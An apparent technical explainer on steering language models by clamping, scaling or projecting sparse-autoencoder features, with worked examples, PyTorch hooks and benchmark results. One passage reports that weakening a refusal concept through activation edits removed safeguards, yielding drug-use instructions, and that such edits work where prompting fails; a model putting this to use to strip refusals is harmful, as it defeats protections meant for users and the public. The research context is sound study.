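The decoder is linear, so the effect of the overwrite is easy to calculate. Let S be the set of clamped features. The original and the edited reconstruction are

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j f_j d_j

x̂' = b_dec + Σ_{j not in S} f_j d_j + Σ_{i in S} c_i d_i = x̂ + Σ_{i in S} (c_i − f_i) d_i

Adding the error e = x − x̂ to the second line cancels x̂ and leaves

x' = x + Σ_{i in S} (c_i − f_i(x)) d_i

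If we keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error, clamping adds a vector along the clamped features' decoder directions, with a strength that depends on the token. The decoder bias and the unclamped features cancel.

Suppose the hook clamps one feature to 5 and d_i has length 1. The hook adds 5d_i at a token where the feature is inactive, 3d_i where its value is 2, and −2d_i where its value is 7. An edit meant to promote the concept therefore weakens it at the tokens where it is strongest. Setting a minimum instead of overwriting the value avoids this, as in `g[..., i] = f[..., i].clamp(min=c)`. PyTorch's `clamp` function limits values to a range, whereas "clamping" in the steering literature means setting a feature to a fixed value.

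The reversal seldom matters at high clamp values, where c_i exceeds f_i almost everywhere. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features beyond the range observed in the SAE's training data to get interesting results. They state clamp values as multiples of the feature's observed maximum, so their "5" means five times that maximum, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' 10 and 12 are plain activation values. Templeton and colleagues also rescaled Claude 3 Sonnet's activations before encoding them, so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. If an SAE expects sx instead of x, the hook has to multiply by s before encoding and divide by s after decoding, and the delta in the stream is (c_i − f_i)d_i/s.

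When a feature is inactive, clamping it to c_i is the same edit as adding c_i d_i. Most features are inactive at most tokens. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, which had between 1 million and 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. For a feature as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge, the two edits are therefore the same until the text refers to the bridge.

The effects of clamping a feature and adding a fixed delta can diverge during generation. If clamping a bridge feature makes the model mention the bridge, the bridge's name becomes part of the text that the layers below the hook process. The feature then activates at those tokens on its own, so the clamp adds less, whereas a fixed delta is still added in full. This should make clamping less prone to runaway repetition, though published tests conflict on which operation steers better overall.

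### Setting a feature to zero

Setting c_i = 0 gives x' = x − f_i d_i, so the hook subtracts the feature's contribution at tokens where the feature is active and leaves other tokens unchanged. The clamp value c_i can also be negative. A ReLU encoder never produces a negative value, but the decoder accepts one, and a negative c_i pushes x in the direction −d_i.

Removing a feature's contribution does not always remove a concept. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied activations dominated by a few enormous values. In the middle layers of the models they tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce this component with one feature that points along the direction, or with dozens of features that each point partly along it, as long as their parts in other directions cancel. The TopK SAEs they trained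 contained between 38 and 106 such partly aligned features per model.

Setting one of these features to zero removes the part of its contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction, so the perpendicular parts of the other features no longer cancel out. In GPT-2, zeroing a single feature could raise perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 17%. Delisle and Tan took the 50 features with the largest effects in each of four models and removed only the perpendicular part of each feature's contribution. This alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. The damage therefore came mostly from the broken cancellation, and a large effect from zeroing a feature is weak evidence that the model depends on the concept in the feature's label.

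These features also depend on the training run. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most influential features had no counterpart in a second SAE that differed only in its random initialization. The two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for 70% and 78% of the variance, were much less affected. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of the feature values largely avoided the problem in every model compared.

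### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show how the edits differ. Take the activation x = (3, 1) and an SAE with two features, no decoder bias, and the decoder directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The encoder computes

f_1 = ReLU(d_1·x − 1) = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2

f_2 = ReLU(d_2·x − 2) = ReLU(2.6 − 2) = 0.6

The reconstruction is 2d_1 + 0.6d_2 = (2.36, 0.48), and the error is (0.64, 0.52). The table shows the results of several edits along d_1 and the feature values that the encoder computes from each edited activation. Projection clamping, described in a later section, sets the component of x along d_1 to the chosen value.

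| Edit | Result | f_1 after re-encoding | f_2 after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.6 |
| Clamp f_1 to 5, keep the error | (6, 1) | 5 | 2.4 |
| Clamp f_1 to 5, drop the error | (5.36, 0.48) | 4.36 | 1.6 |
| Add 5d_1 | (8, 1) | 7 | 3.6 |
| Projection clamping to 5 | (5, 1) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Drop the error, no clamping | (2.36, 0.48) | 1.36 | 0 |

Clamping f_1 to 5 while keeping the error term raises f_2 from 0.6 to 2.4, although the hook doesn't set f_2 directly. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so moving the activation by 3 along d_1 also moves it by 1.8 along d_2. Superposition makes this interference between directions unavoidable. Later layers don't run the SAE's encoder, but any neuron or attention head that reads along d_2 receives the same extra 1.8.

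Re-encoding gives exactly 5 for f_1 only because the toy encoder projects onto the decoder directions. Real SAEs learn separate encoder weights, so the re-encoded value of a clamped feature usually differs somewhat from c_i.

### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

If the hook leaves out the error, it returns

x' = x + Σ_{i in S} (c_i − f_i(x)) d_i − e

At every edited position, the extra term removes whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, even where the clamp changes nothing. For example, a hook that sets a rare feature to zero leaves nearly every token's activation unchanged if it keeps the error, but replaces all of them with approximations if it drops the error. In the toy example, this substitution alone removes the second feature, as the last row of the table shows.

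An SAE's reconstruction can lose much of the original activation. The reconstructions in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. Even a much higher score can mislead when one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models in that comparison, SAEs with 64 active features missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance. For the published Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the unexplained share is about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as in total.

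To measure how the loss affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions, edit nothing else, and record the rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Delisle and Tan call this rise the splice cost. They reduced it by up to 44%, with the same number of active features, by using SAEs that don't handle the dominant direction. They removed that component before encoding and added it back after decoding. This suggests that in the worst-affected models, a good part of the splice cost came from a component that the SAE didn't need to reconstruct.

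Most SAEs learn only to match activations. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) added a short final phase that also trained the SAE to preserve the model's output probabilities, which significantly improved cross-entropy. Several versions of this fine-tuning gave similar gains, but the gains didn't add up when the versions were combined, which suggests that they all correct the same fault. Results on other measures of SAE quality were mixed.

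Scaling curves usually suggest that reconstruction error falls as an SAE's dictionary grows. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that the best fit for this error against the number of features is a power law plus a constant. If this fit holds for still larger SAEs, some error will remain at any size.

Keeping the error e is therefore the better default for steering, but there are two main reasons to drop it. The first is to suppress a concept more fully. If the SAE captures only part of the concept, setting its feature to zero leaves the rest in e. Dropping e removes that too, along with everything else in it. The second is to evaluate methods. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compare SAEs with other ways of reading concepts from activations, and they drop the error so that a method's inaccuracy counts against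 it. They acknowledge that the decoded activations may be unlike any the model normally produces, but expect such edits to work anyway because the residual stream is a sum.

The right baseline depends on whether the SAE's reconstruction error is kept. If it is kept, the model with no feature clamped behaves as it did originally, apart from rounding, so the original model can serve as the baseline. If the error is dropped, the baseline should be the model with the SAE inserted and no feature edited, because a comparison with the original model would count the damage from the reconstruction as an effect of the clamp.

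A hook that drops the reconstruction error should also skip the first token. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance when the first token is included and 3% when it is excluded. Even a small relative error in reconstructing that token's activation could be large compared with the other tokens' activations.

### Projection clamping

Some programs use the word "clamp" for an operation that needs no encoder. Given a direction d of length 1, it sets the activation's component along d to a target c:

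x' = x + (c − d·x) d

The part of x perpendicular to d stays the same. The *Interventions* documentation page for steerkit, a Python steering library, calls this operation `apply_clamp`. In the published code for a demonstration that makes Llama 3.1 8B talk about the Eiffel Tower, the `clamp_intensity` setting does the same thing. The code takes SAE decoder directions from a file, subtracts the activation's existing projection onto each one, and adds the direction back at the chosen strength. It never loads an encoder, so it cannot compute the feature's activation value. This is projection clamping, and results obtained with it don't automatically apply to feature clamping.

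The two operations differ because the projection contains more than the feature. If d_i has length 1, substituting the SAE's decomposition of x gives

d_i·x = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (d_i·d_j) + d_i·b_dec + d_i·e

In the worked example, the projection onto d_1 is 3, of which the feature itself contributes 2, the overlap with the second feature contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the error contributes 0.64. With a target of 5, feature clamping replaces only the 2 and moves the activation to (6, 1), while projection clamping replaces the whole 3 and moves it to (5, 1).

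The difference is clearest when the target is zero. Feature clamping does nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, while projection clamping removes the component along d_i at every token, including whatever other features, the bias and the error contribute to it. Projection clamping erases the direction more thoroughly but also alters many tokens unrelated to the concept.

steerkit's documentation describes projection clamping as more predictable than addition, since the result doesn't depend on the signal that was already there. This is true of the component along d. How strongly the text then expresses the concept still depends on the rest of the activation, which the edit leaves as it was.

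The choice of method matters less at high strengths. With a value of 50 in the worked example, addition gives (53, 1), feature clamping with the error kept gives (51, 1), and projection clamping gives (50, 1). The differences don't grow with the strength, because they come only from what x already contained along d_1.

### Scaling a feature and clamping it only where it is active

Instead of giving a feature a fixed value, a hook can multiply its current value by a factor γ. With the error kept, this gives

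x' = x + (γ − 1) f_i(x) d_i

Multiplying a feature's activation by 1 changes nothing, multiplying by 0 removes the feature's contribution, and multiplying by more than 1 amplifies it. An inactive feature stays at zero whatever the factor, so scaling can strengthen a concept already in the text but cannot introduce a new one. Tripling f_1 in the worked example adds 4d_1 and gives (7, 1).

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) compares scaling SAE features with adding to them in Whisper, a speech recognition model that sometimes transcribes words nobody said. The scaling version multiplies the features that favour correct transcription by α and those that favour invented text by 1/α. The additive version shifts the selected feature values by an offset. Both versions then replace the original activation with the decoded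 result, which discards the SAE's reconstruction error. If that error were added back, the additive version would be equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the activation and would need no SAE at run time.

steerkit also offers a multiplicative edit, but it scales the projection instead of the feature value. The projection is almost never exactly zero, so this version changes nearly every token. Where the projection happens to be negative, amplifying it pushes the activation further away from the concept. Tripling the projection in the worked example gives (9, 1).

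Bhalla and colleagues argue that the same constant can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts, so they set the edited feature to α times the largest feature value at that token. When α is above 1, the edited feature is always the strongest one. In the worked example, the largest value is 2, so with α = 2 the hook would set f_1 to 4. Unlike scaling the feature's own value, this rule can switch on an inactive feature.

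A hook can also clamp a feature only where it is already active:

```python
g[..., i] = torch.where(f[..., i] > 0, c, f[..., i])
```

Clamping a feature only on tokens where it is already active leaves unrelated tokens alone and gives every mention of the concept the same strength. But like scaling, it can't introduce a concept that is absent from the text. It also turns a small difference in the input into a large one in the output. With a ReLU encoder, a token with a feature value of 0.01 receives almost the full push, while a token whose pre-activation is just below zero receives none. Weak activations often come from loosely related text, so clamping can also change tokens that aren't relevant. Raising the threshold above zero reduces these false positives but misses more of the faint mentions.

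### Several features at once

One concept often corresponds to several related features. Templeton and colleagues suspect that single features must be clamped to extreme values because a feature tends to be active together with several correlated ones in ordinary text, whereas the clamp raises it alone. Clamping a group of related features to moderate values might therefore produce activations closer to those the later layers normally receive.

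The same algorithm can clamp several features at once. It reads all the feature values from the original x before overwriting any, so the order of the pairs doesn't matter and the deltas add up. But each delta also moves the activation along the other features' directions. If the worked example clamps f_1 to 5 and f_2 to 3, the deltas 3d_1 and 2.4d_2 give the activation (7.44, 2.92). Re-encoding it gives 6.44 and 4.8, so both features overshoot their targets. Related features often have similar decoder directions, which makes the overshoot larger.

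The overlap can also prevent a clamp from suppressing a feature. Suppose the hook clamps f_1 to 5 and f_2 to 0. The result is (5.64, 0.52), and re-encoding it gives f_2 = 1.8, three times its value before the edit.

O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features of Phi-3 Mini to the same value and noted that a shared value may not be the best choice. The features overlap, and they may also have quite different natural ranges. Giving each feature its own value is more sensible, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

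The Eiffel Tower code applies projection clamping to several directions one after another, and each step changes the components that earlier steps set. Starting from (3, 1), setting the component along d_1 to 5 and then the component along d_2 to 4 gives (5.12, 1.16). The reverse order gives (5, 2.12). In each case, only the component set last matches its target exactly.

To meet all the targets at once, the hook has to account for the overlaps. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions, and c the list of targets. The smallest edit that meets every target is

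x' = x + D (DᵀD)⁻¹ (c − Dᵀx)

as long as no direction is a combination of the others. In the example, this gives (5, 1.25), whose components along d_1 and d_2 are exactly 5 and 4. If two directions are nearly parallel and their targets differ, however, the formula demands an enormous edit.

Clamping at several layers changes the residual stream less than adding a vector at each of them, because the added vectors accumulate. When projection clamping sets the same direction to the same value at five successive layers, each later clamp only corrects what the layers in between have changed. Feature clamping behaves similarly if each layer's SAE has a matching feature that activates in response to the earlier edit, but SAEs trained separately on different layers may not have one.

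### Editing after TopK selection

The algorithm edits feature values after a TopK encoder has selected the K largest scores. If it raises a feature outside that set, the decoder receives K + 1 active features. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' SAE for Phi-3 Mini keeps 32 of 24,576 features, so clamping one inactive feature gives 33. If the algorithm edited the scores before the selection instead, the raised feature would displace the weakest of the 32.

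Under TopK, a feature can be zero even when its concept is present. Suppose the SAE in the worked example keeps only its largest feature. The scores are still 2 and 0.6, but f_2 is now zero because its score is smaller than f_1's. The part of the activation that f_2 explained is now part of the error.

A hook that keeps the error will then edit f_2 by the wrong amount. Clamping f_2 to 5 adds 5d_2, whereas with the original encoder it would add 4.4d_2. Clamping f_2 to 0 changes nothing, so the second concept remains in the stream as part of e. Whether suppression works at a given token can therefore depend on how many unrelated features are stronger there.

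JumpReLU has a milder form of the same fault. When a feature is below its threshold, whatever it would have contributed stays in the error, but whether this happens doesn't depend on the other features. This makes JumpReLU SAEs, including those converted from TopK, easier to use for consistent suppression.

### Running cost

How much computation clamping takes depends heavily on the implementation. The SAE in the code above has 16,384 features and Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the encoder and decoder matrices have about 37.7 million entries each. Encoding a token takes one multiplication per entry, and so does decoding if the program doesn't skip the zeros in f. The hook above encodes once and decodes twice, which takes about 113 million multiplications per token. Adding a stored vector instead takes 2,304 additions per token.

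The model has about 2.6 billion weights and performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so the full hook adds about 4% to the arithmetic. With 262,144 features and the same stream width, the hook would need 16 times as many multiplications, about 1.8 billion per token, or around 70% of the model's own total. In 32-bit precision, the smaller SAE's two matrices occupy about 300 megabytes of memory, compared with 9 kilobytes for a stored vector.

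*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) avoids this computation by preparing a steering vector in advance, multiplying the feature's decoder direction by its maximum activation and a coefficient. The paper presents the method as a simplified version of Templeton and colleagues' procedure. The result is ordinary addition, because the stored vector does not depend on the feature's current value.

True feature clamping can be almost as cheap if the hook keeps the error. The formula x' = x + Σ(c_i − f_i(x))d_i contains only the clamped features, so the program needs only their encoder and decoder weights. For a JumpReLU SAE such as those in Gemma Scope, the hook can be this short:

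```python
ids = torch.tensor([1000, 2000], device="cuda")
c = torch.tensor([80.0, 0.0], device="cuda")
W_in, b_in = sae.W_enc[:, ids].detach(), sae.b_enc[ids].detach()
threshold, W_out = sae.threshold[ids].detach(), sae.W_dec[ids].detach()

def clamp_fast(x, hook):
    s = x @ W_in + b_in
    f = torch.relu(s) * (s > threshold)
    return x + (c - f) @ W_out
```

For two features, this takes about 9,000 multiplications per token instead of 113 million, and the program can delete the rest of the SAE after copying the four small arrays. The result should match the full hook's up to rounding, but it is worth checking on a few sentences because some SAEs also rescale the input or subtract the decoder bias from it before encoding.

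With a TopK SAE, the hook can avoid running the full decoder but not the full encoder, because it has to compute every feature's score to know whether the clamped feature is among the K largest. Dropping the error takes the most computation for every type of SAE, because the hook then has to build the entire reconstruction at each token.

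## What the edit does to the generated text

A weak steering edit barely changes the text, while a very strong one makes it incoherent. When Templeton and colleagues clamped features of Claude 3 Sonnet to around 100 times their observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Steering is useful at intermediate strengths, where the model still answers the question but works the chosen concept into its answer.

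### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example, from May 2024, uses a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. According to Templeton and colleagues, essentially all its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The feature responds to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

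Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer that otherwise contained none. The researchers had interpreted both features from texts that activate them. Although the edits switched the features on in conversations where they were inactive, the effects on the output matched those interpretations, which was not guaranteed.

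Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public demo the same week. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. Most of its replies mentioned the bridge, whether or not it was relevant. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement doesn't give the clamp value, so the demo may not have used the factor of 10 from the paper's experiment.

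The toll answer shows that steering differs from inserting a phrase, because the answer responds to the question and uses a true connection between the bridge and a small sum of money. The model's later layers evidently still had access to the prompt and to general knowledge about the bridge.

Anthropic called the edit precise and surgical, but warned that the model might behave in unexpected, even jarring ways. "Surgical" fairly describes an edit to one feature in 34 million, but it describes the effect less well, since the model brings up a bridge in most conversations. The published answers are a few chosen examples. The demo may also be harder to reproduce than it looks, as dlouapre found when building an Eiffel Tower version with Llama 3.1 8B.

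### Scoring a steered answer

To compare steering methods, researchers need a score that counts both the concept and the damage. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, have a language model judge each answer on three criteria: how well it incorporates the concept (c), how well it relates to the user's instruction (i), and how fluent it is (f). Each criterion gets 0, 1 or 2 points. The overall score is the harmonic mean

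S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with S = 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An excellent answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, and so does a fluent essay about the concept that ignores the question.

The judge gives only whole points, so an answer's overall score is either 0 or at least 1. If a method averages 0.2, therefore, no more than a fifth of its answers earned points on each of the three criteria.

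Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma 2 9B, at layers 20 and 31. For each of these four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. For each concept, the models responded to ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths, writing up to 128 tokens per response. The researchers used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept and method, and the other five to calculate the reported score.

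This design tests each method at its best strength without rewarding lucky answers. Its main weakness is that 128-token answers leave little room for faults that build up slowly, such as repetition.

### SAE features compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues generated 144 training examples per concept for the methods that learn from examples. Half were answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the model being tested. The SAE method used none of this data. For that method, they took the feature whose label named the concept and added its decoder direction to the residual stream. A separate test compares this with clamping.

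In the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt for the concept, and the program puts that prompt before the user's instruction. The fine-tuning baselines are full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights; LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices; and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations.

Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector w to detect the concept and to produce it. For the activation h_t at each position, the detection score is

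a_t = ReLU(h_t · w)

During training, ReFT-r1 averages the k largest detection scores in the text, multiplies the vector w by this average and adds the result to the activation at every position. The loss is lower when w makes the desired answer more probable, and it penalises detection scores outside the top k. The same vector is therefore trained both to detect the concept and to produce text that contains it. After training, steering with ReFT-r1 just adds αw to the activations.

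The average overall scores, out of 2, were:

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference of means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
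| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

The full fine-tuning scores cover only 20 concepts, because of the cost.

An average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six answers steered with an SAE feature earned points on all three criteria, even at the strength that worked best for that concept. More than half of the answers did when the 9-billion-parameter model was prompted instead. Prompting improved a lot with model size, whereas the results of steering with SAE features hardly changed. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model but fell far behind on the larger one.

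Difference of means beat the SAE features in 58.7% of concept-by-concept comparisons, and ReFT-r1 beat them in 81.8%, with each tie counted as half a win. The paper's text gives 61.6% and 88.0%, but its results table supports the lower figures.

Poor labels are one possible reason for the SAE features' low scores. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. To check this, they used the training examples to select new features. For each concept, they picked the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features detected concepts much better, raising the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it from 0.695 to 0.917. But the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

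Better detection alone evidently does not fix steering, which fits the distinction between what activates a feature and what its decoder direction does. There may be other causes too. For example, Wu and colleagues steered the 2-billion-parameter chat model using SAEs trained on its base model.

Templeton and colleagues had reached a more favourable result for SAE features a year earlier. For each of seven concepts, they compared a feature with a difference-of-means vector computed from a handful of examples, tuning the strengths by hand. The vectors worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features steered the model usefully.

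The two results conflict less than they seem. Templeton and colleagues chose the seven concepts because feature steering had already worked for them, and computed their vectors from far fewer examples than the 144 in AxBench. They expected that with more data, vectors computed without an SAE could match or beat the features. In their view, the main advantage of features is that they offer abstractions nobody thought to specify in advance. AxBench doesn't measure this advantage because it starts from a given list of concepts.

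In AxBench, stronger edits made answers less relevant to the instruction for every method. At the later layers, the concept score generally kept rising with strength, but at the earlier layers it rose and then fell as answers lost the concept too. ReFT-r1 gave the highest concept score at any given level of relevance.

Later work, such as the prompt-only vectors of Bao and colleagues, has improved steering on AxBench but has not settled how it compares with prompting. *SteeringControl* (2025) tests five popular steering methods on safety-related behaviours rather than topics, using Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. How well steering worked depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and some combinations also severely changed other behaviours. AxBench's ranking, which is based on two Gemma models and mostly concrete topics, may therefore not carry over to, say, reducing sycophancy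 in a Llama model.

### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

A larger study gives a more optimistic view of steering. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues released *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), they identified and steered 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations, in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

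Their vectors come from a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that learns which directions in its input matter for a prediction. It first fits a function f that predicts from an activation x whether the concept is present. It then measures how strongly f responds to movement in each direction, by averaging over the training examples:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

Here ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of f at example i, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The algorithm then refits f with more weight on the directions that M marks as important, recomputes M, and repeats both steps for several rounds. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which f changes most.

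If f were linear, with f(x) = w·x, its gradient would be w at every example, and the top eigenvector would be w scaled to length 1. The method would find the same direction as linear regression. It can do better when the relation between the activations and the concept is nonlinear, because the gradients differ between examples and M combines them.

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the algorithm still has to determine which direction strengthens the concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), which extends the method, computes a correlation and flips the vector if the correlation is negative. The paper compares recursive feature machines with difference of means, principal components and two kinds of regression, and orients all the vectors this way. It reports steering nearly twice as many of the 512 concepts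 as earlier methods did.

According to UC San Diego, finding a concept's vector and steering with it took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples. The vectors worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. Steering improved the models at some narrow tasks, such as translating code from Python to C++.

Editing activations also removed safeguards. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal, one model gave instructions for using cocaine, and another answer contained Social Security numbers, though it is unclear whether they were real. When they strengthened a conspiracy mindset, a model said a satellite image of the Earth was part of a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat.

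Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". This seems at odds with AxBench, where prompting beat every steering method, but the two studies test different things. Most AxBench concepts are topics that a model will readily write about if prompted. Developers train models to keep refusing whatever the prompt says, but an edit can weaken refusal without relying on the model to follow an instruction. Prompting is probably better for adding a topic, and steering is more useful when the model would not follow the prompt.

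The *Science* study also found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. In AxBench, with either SAE features or difference of means, the larger Gemma model was hardly easier to steer than the smaller one. In a 2025 experiment by Ali and colleagues, contrastive activation addition was less effective on larger Llama 2 models. These studies used different vectors, models and measures of success, so there is no general rule yet about size. The *Science* study's finding also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of age, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than their number of parameters. The researchers could not test closed commercial models, which are the largest.

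### Recovery while the edit is still active

Steering can fail partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama-3.3-70B answering a question about calculating probability while a hook added the direction of an SAE feature for body positions at every token. The model began with standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation of probability, though the steering continued. The second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

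To measure how often this happens, McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 prompts asking for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered each answer with an unrelated feature. They excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer to each prompt. Where labels were available, they also excluded features with abstract labels, because it is harder to judge whether such a feature has taken an answer off topic.

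If the edit is too weak, the model has nothing to recover from, and if it is too strong, the model can only produce gibberish. For each feature, the researchers therefore searched for the strength at which the first attempt averaged 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku then split each answer into attempts, counting a new one only after explicit words such as "let me try again", and scored each attempt on how well it addressed the prompt.

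In Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers contained more than one attempt. In about half of these, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so successful recoveries made up 3.8% of all answers. The rate was below 1% in each of the other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2.

Several controls support the basic observation. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest. The effect didn't depend on SAE directions, since vectors computed from the titles of random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6% (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

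The comparison between models is weaker evidence. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, although its SAE came from layer 50, because they found the results clearer at layer 33. In three of the smaller models, they steered about 60% of the way through the network. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore had more than 40 layers after the edit that could counteract it, compared with about a dozen in Llama-3.1-8B. Depth can't fully explain the difference between models, because the largest Gemma model was also steered close to the middle and still rarely recovered. But the researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

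Reading its own off-topic text can be enough to make the model restart its answer, so it doesn't need to detect the edit inside its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers, placed them at the start of a new answer, and let the model continue without steering. The new run had the off-topic words but none of the edited activations. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same prompts with steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The active edit therefore makes restarts both rarer and less successful.

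It is harder to explain why the answer stays on topic afterwards. Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, they serve as context that makes further relevant text more likely. To see how much this contributes, the researchers scored three kinds of steered text for relevance, using 447 recoveries. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's own corrected text. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5.

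On-topic context thus accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the specific words the model uses to correct itself may be more effective context than a generic passage, or that the act of correcting engages some internal mechanism. Selection could also contribute, because the 447 cases were chosen for their successful second attempts, while the text in the other two conditions was not filtered for success.

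Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if its answer went off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A line in the prompt can therefore work against a steering edit, which may explain why an edit works in one application and fails in another with a different system prompt.

Training was less effective. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. It had learned the phrases without getting better at returning to the question. They tested only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training.

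The 3.8% figure covers only recoveries announced in the text. A model might also return to the question without comment, and smaller models might do so as often as large ones. The researchers tried to count these cases with a second judge, but it gave high scores to answers in which a human rater saw little recovery, so they didn't use it for any of their figures.

McKenzie and colleagues also note, in a list of open questions, that they steered models only towards harmless subjects, not harmful content. If models recover from harmful steering too, this would protect them against some attacks on their activations, but it could also undo an edit that a developer had added for safety.

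### Testing whether a feature causes a behaviour

Editing a feature can also show what it does. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no function. Changing the feature's value and watching the output tests directly whether it has one. Anthropic's researchers applied this test to features linked to deception and dangerous code, among others, because such features would matter for safety if they influence behaviour.

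Their feature for errors in code was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, which suggests that it represents mistakes in programs. When the researchers gave the model a correct Python function and clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum, the model made up an error message. Given a faulty function and with the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted the result that the code would have produced without the bug. With the same clamp and a prompt ending in the marker for a new line of Python input, it rewrote the function correctly.

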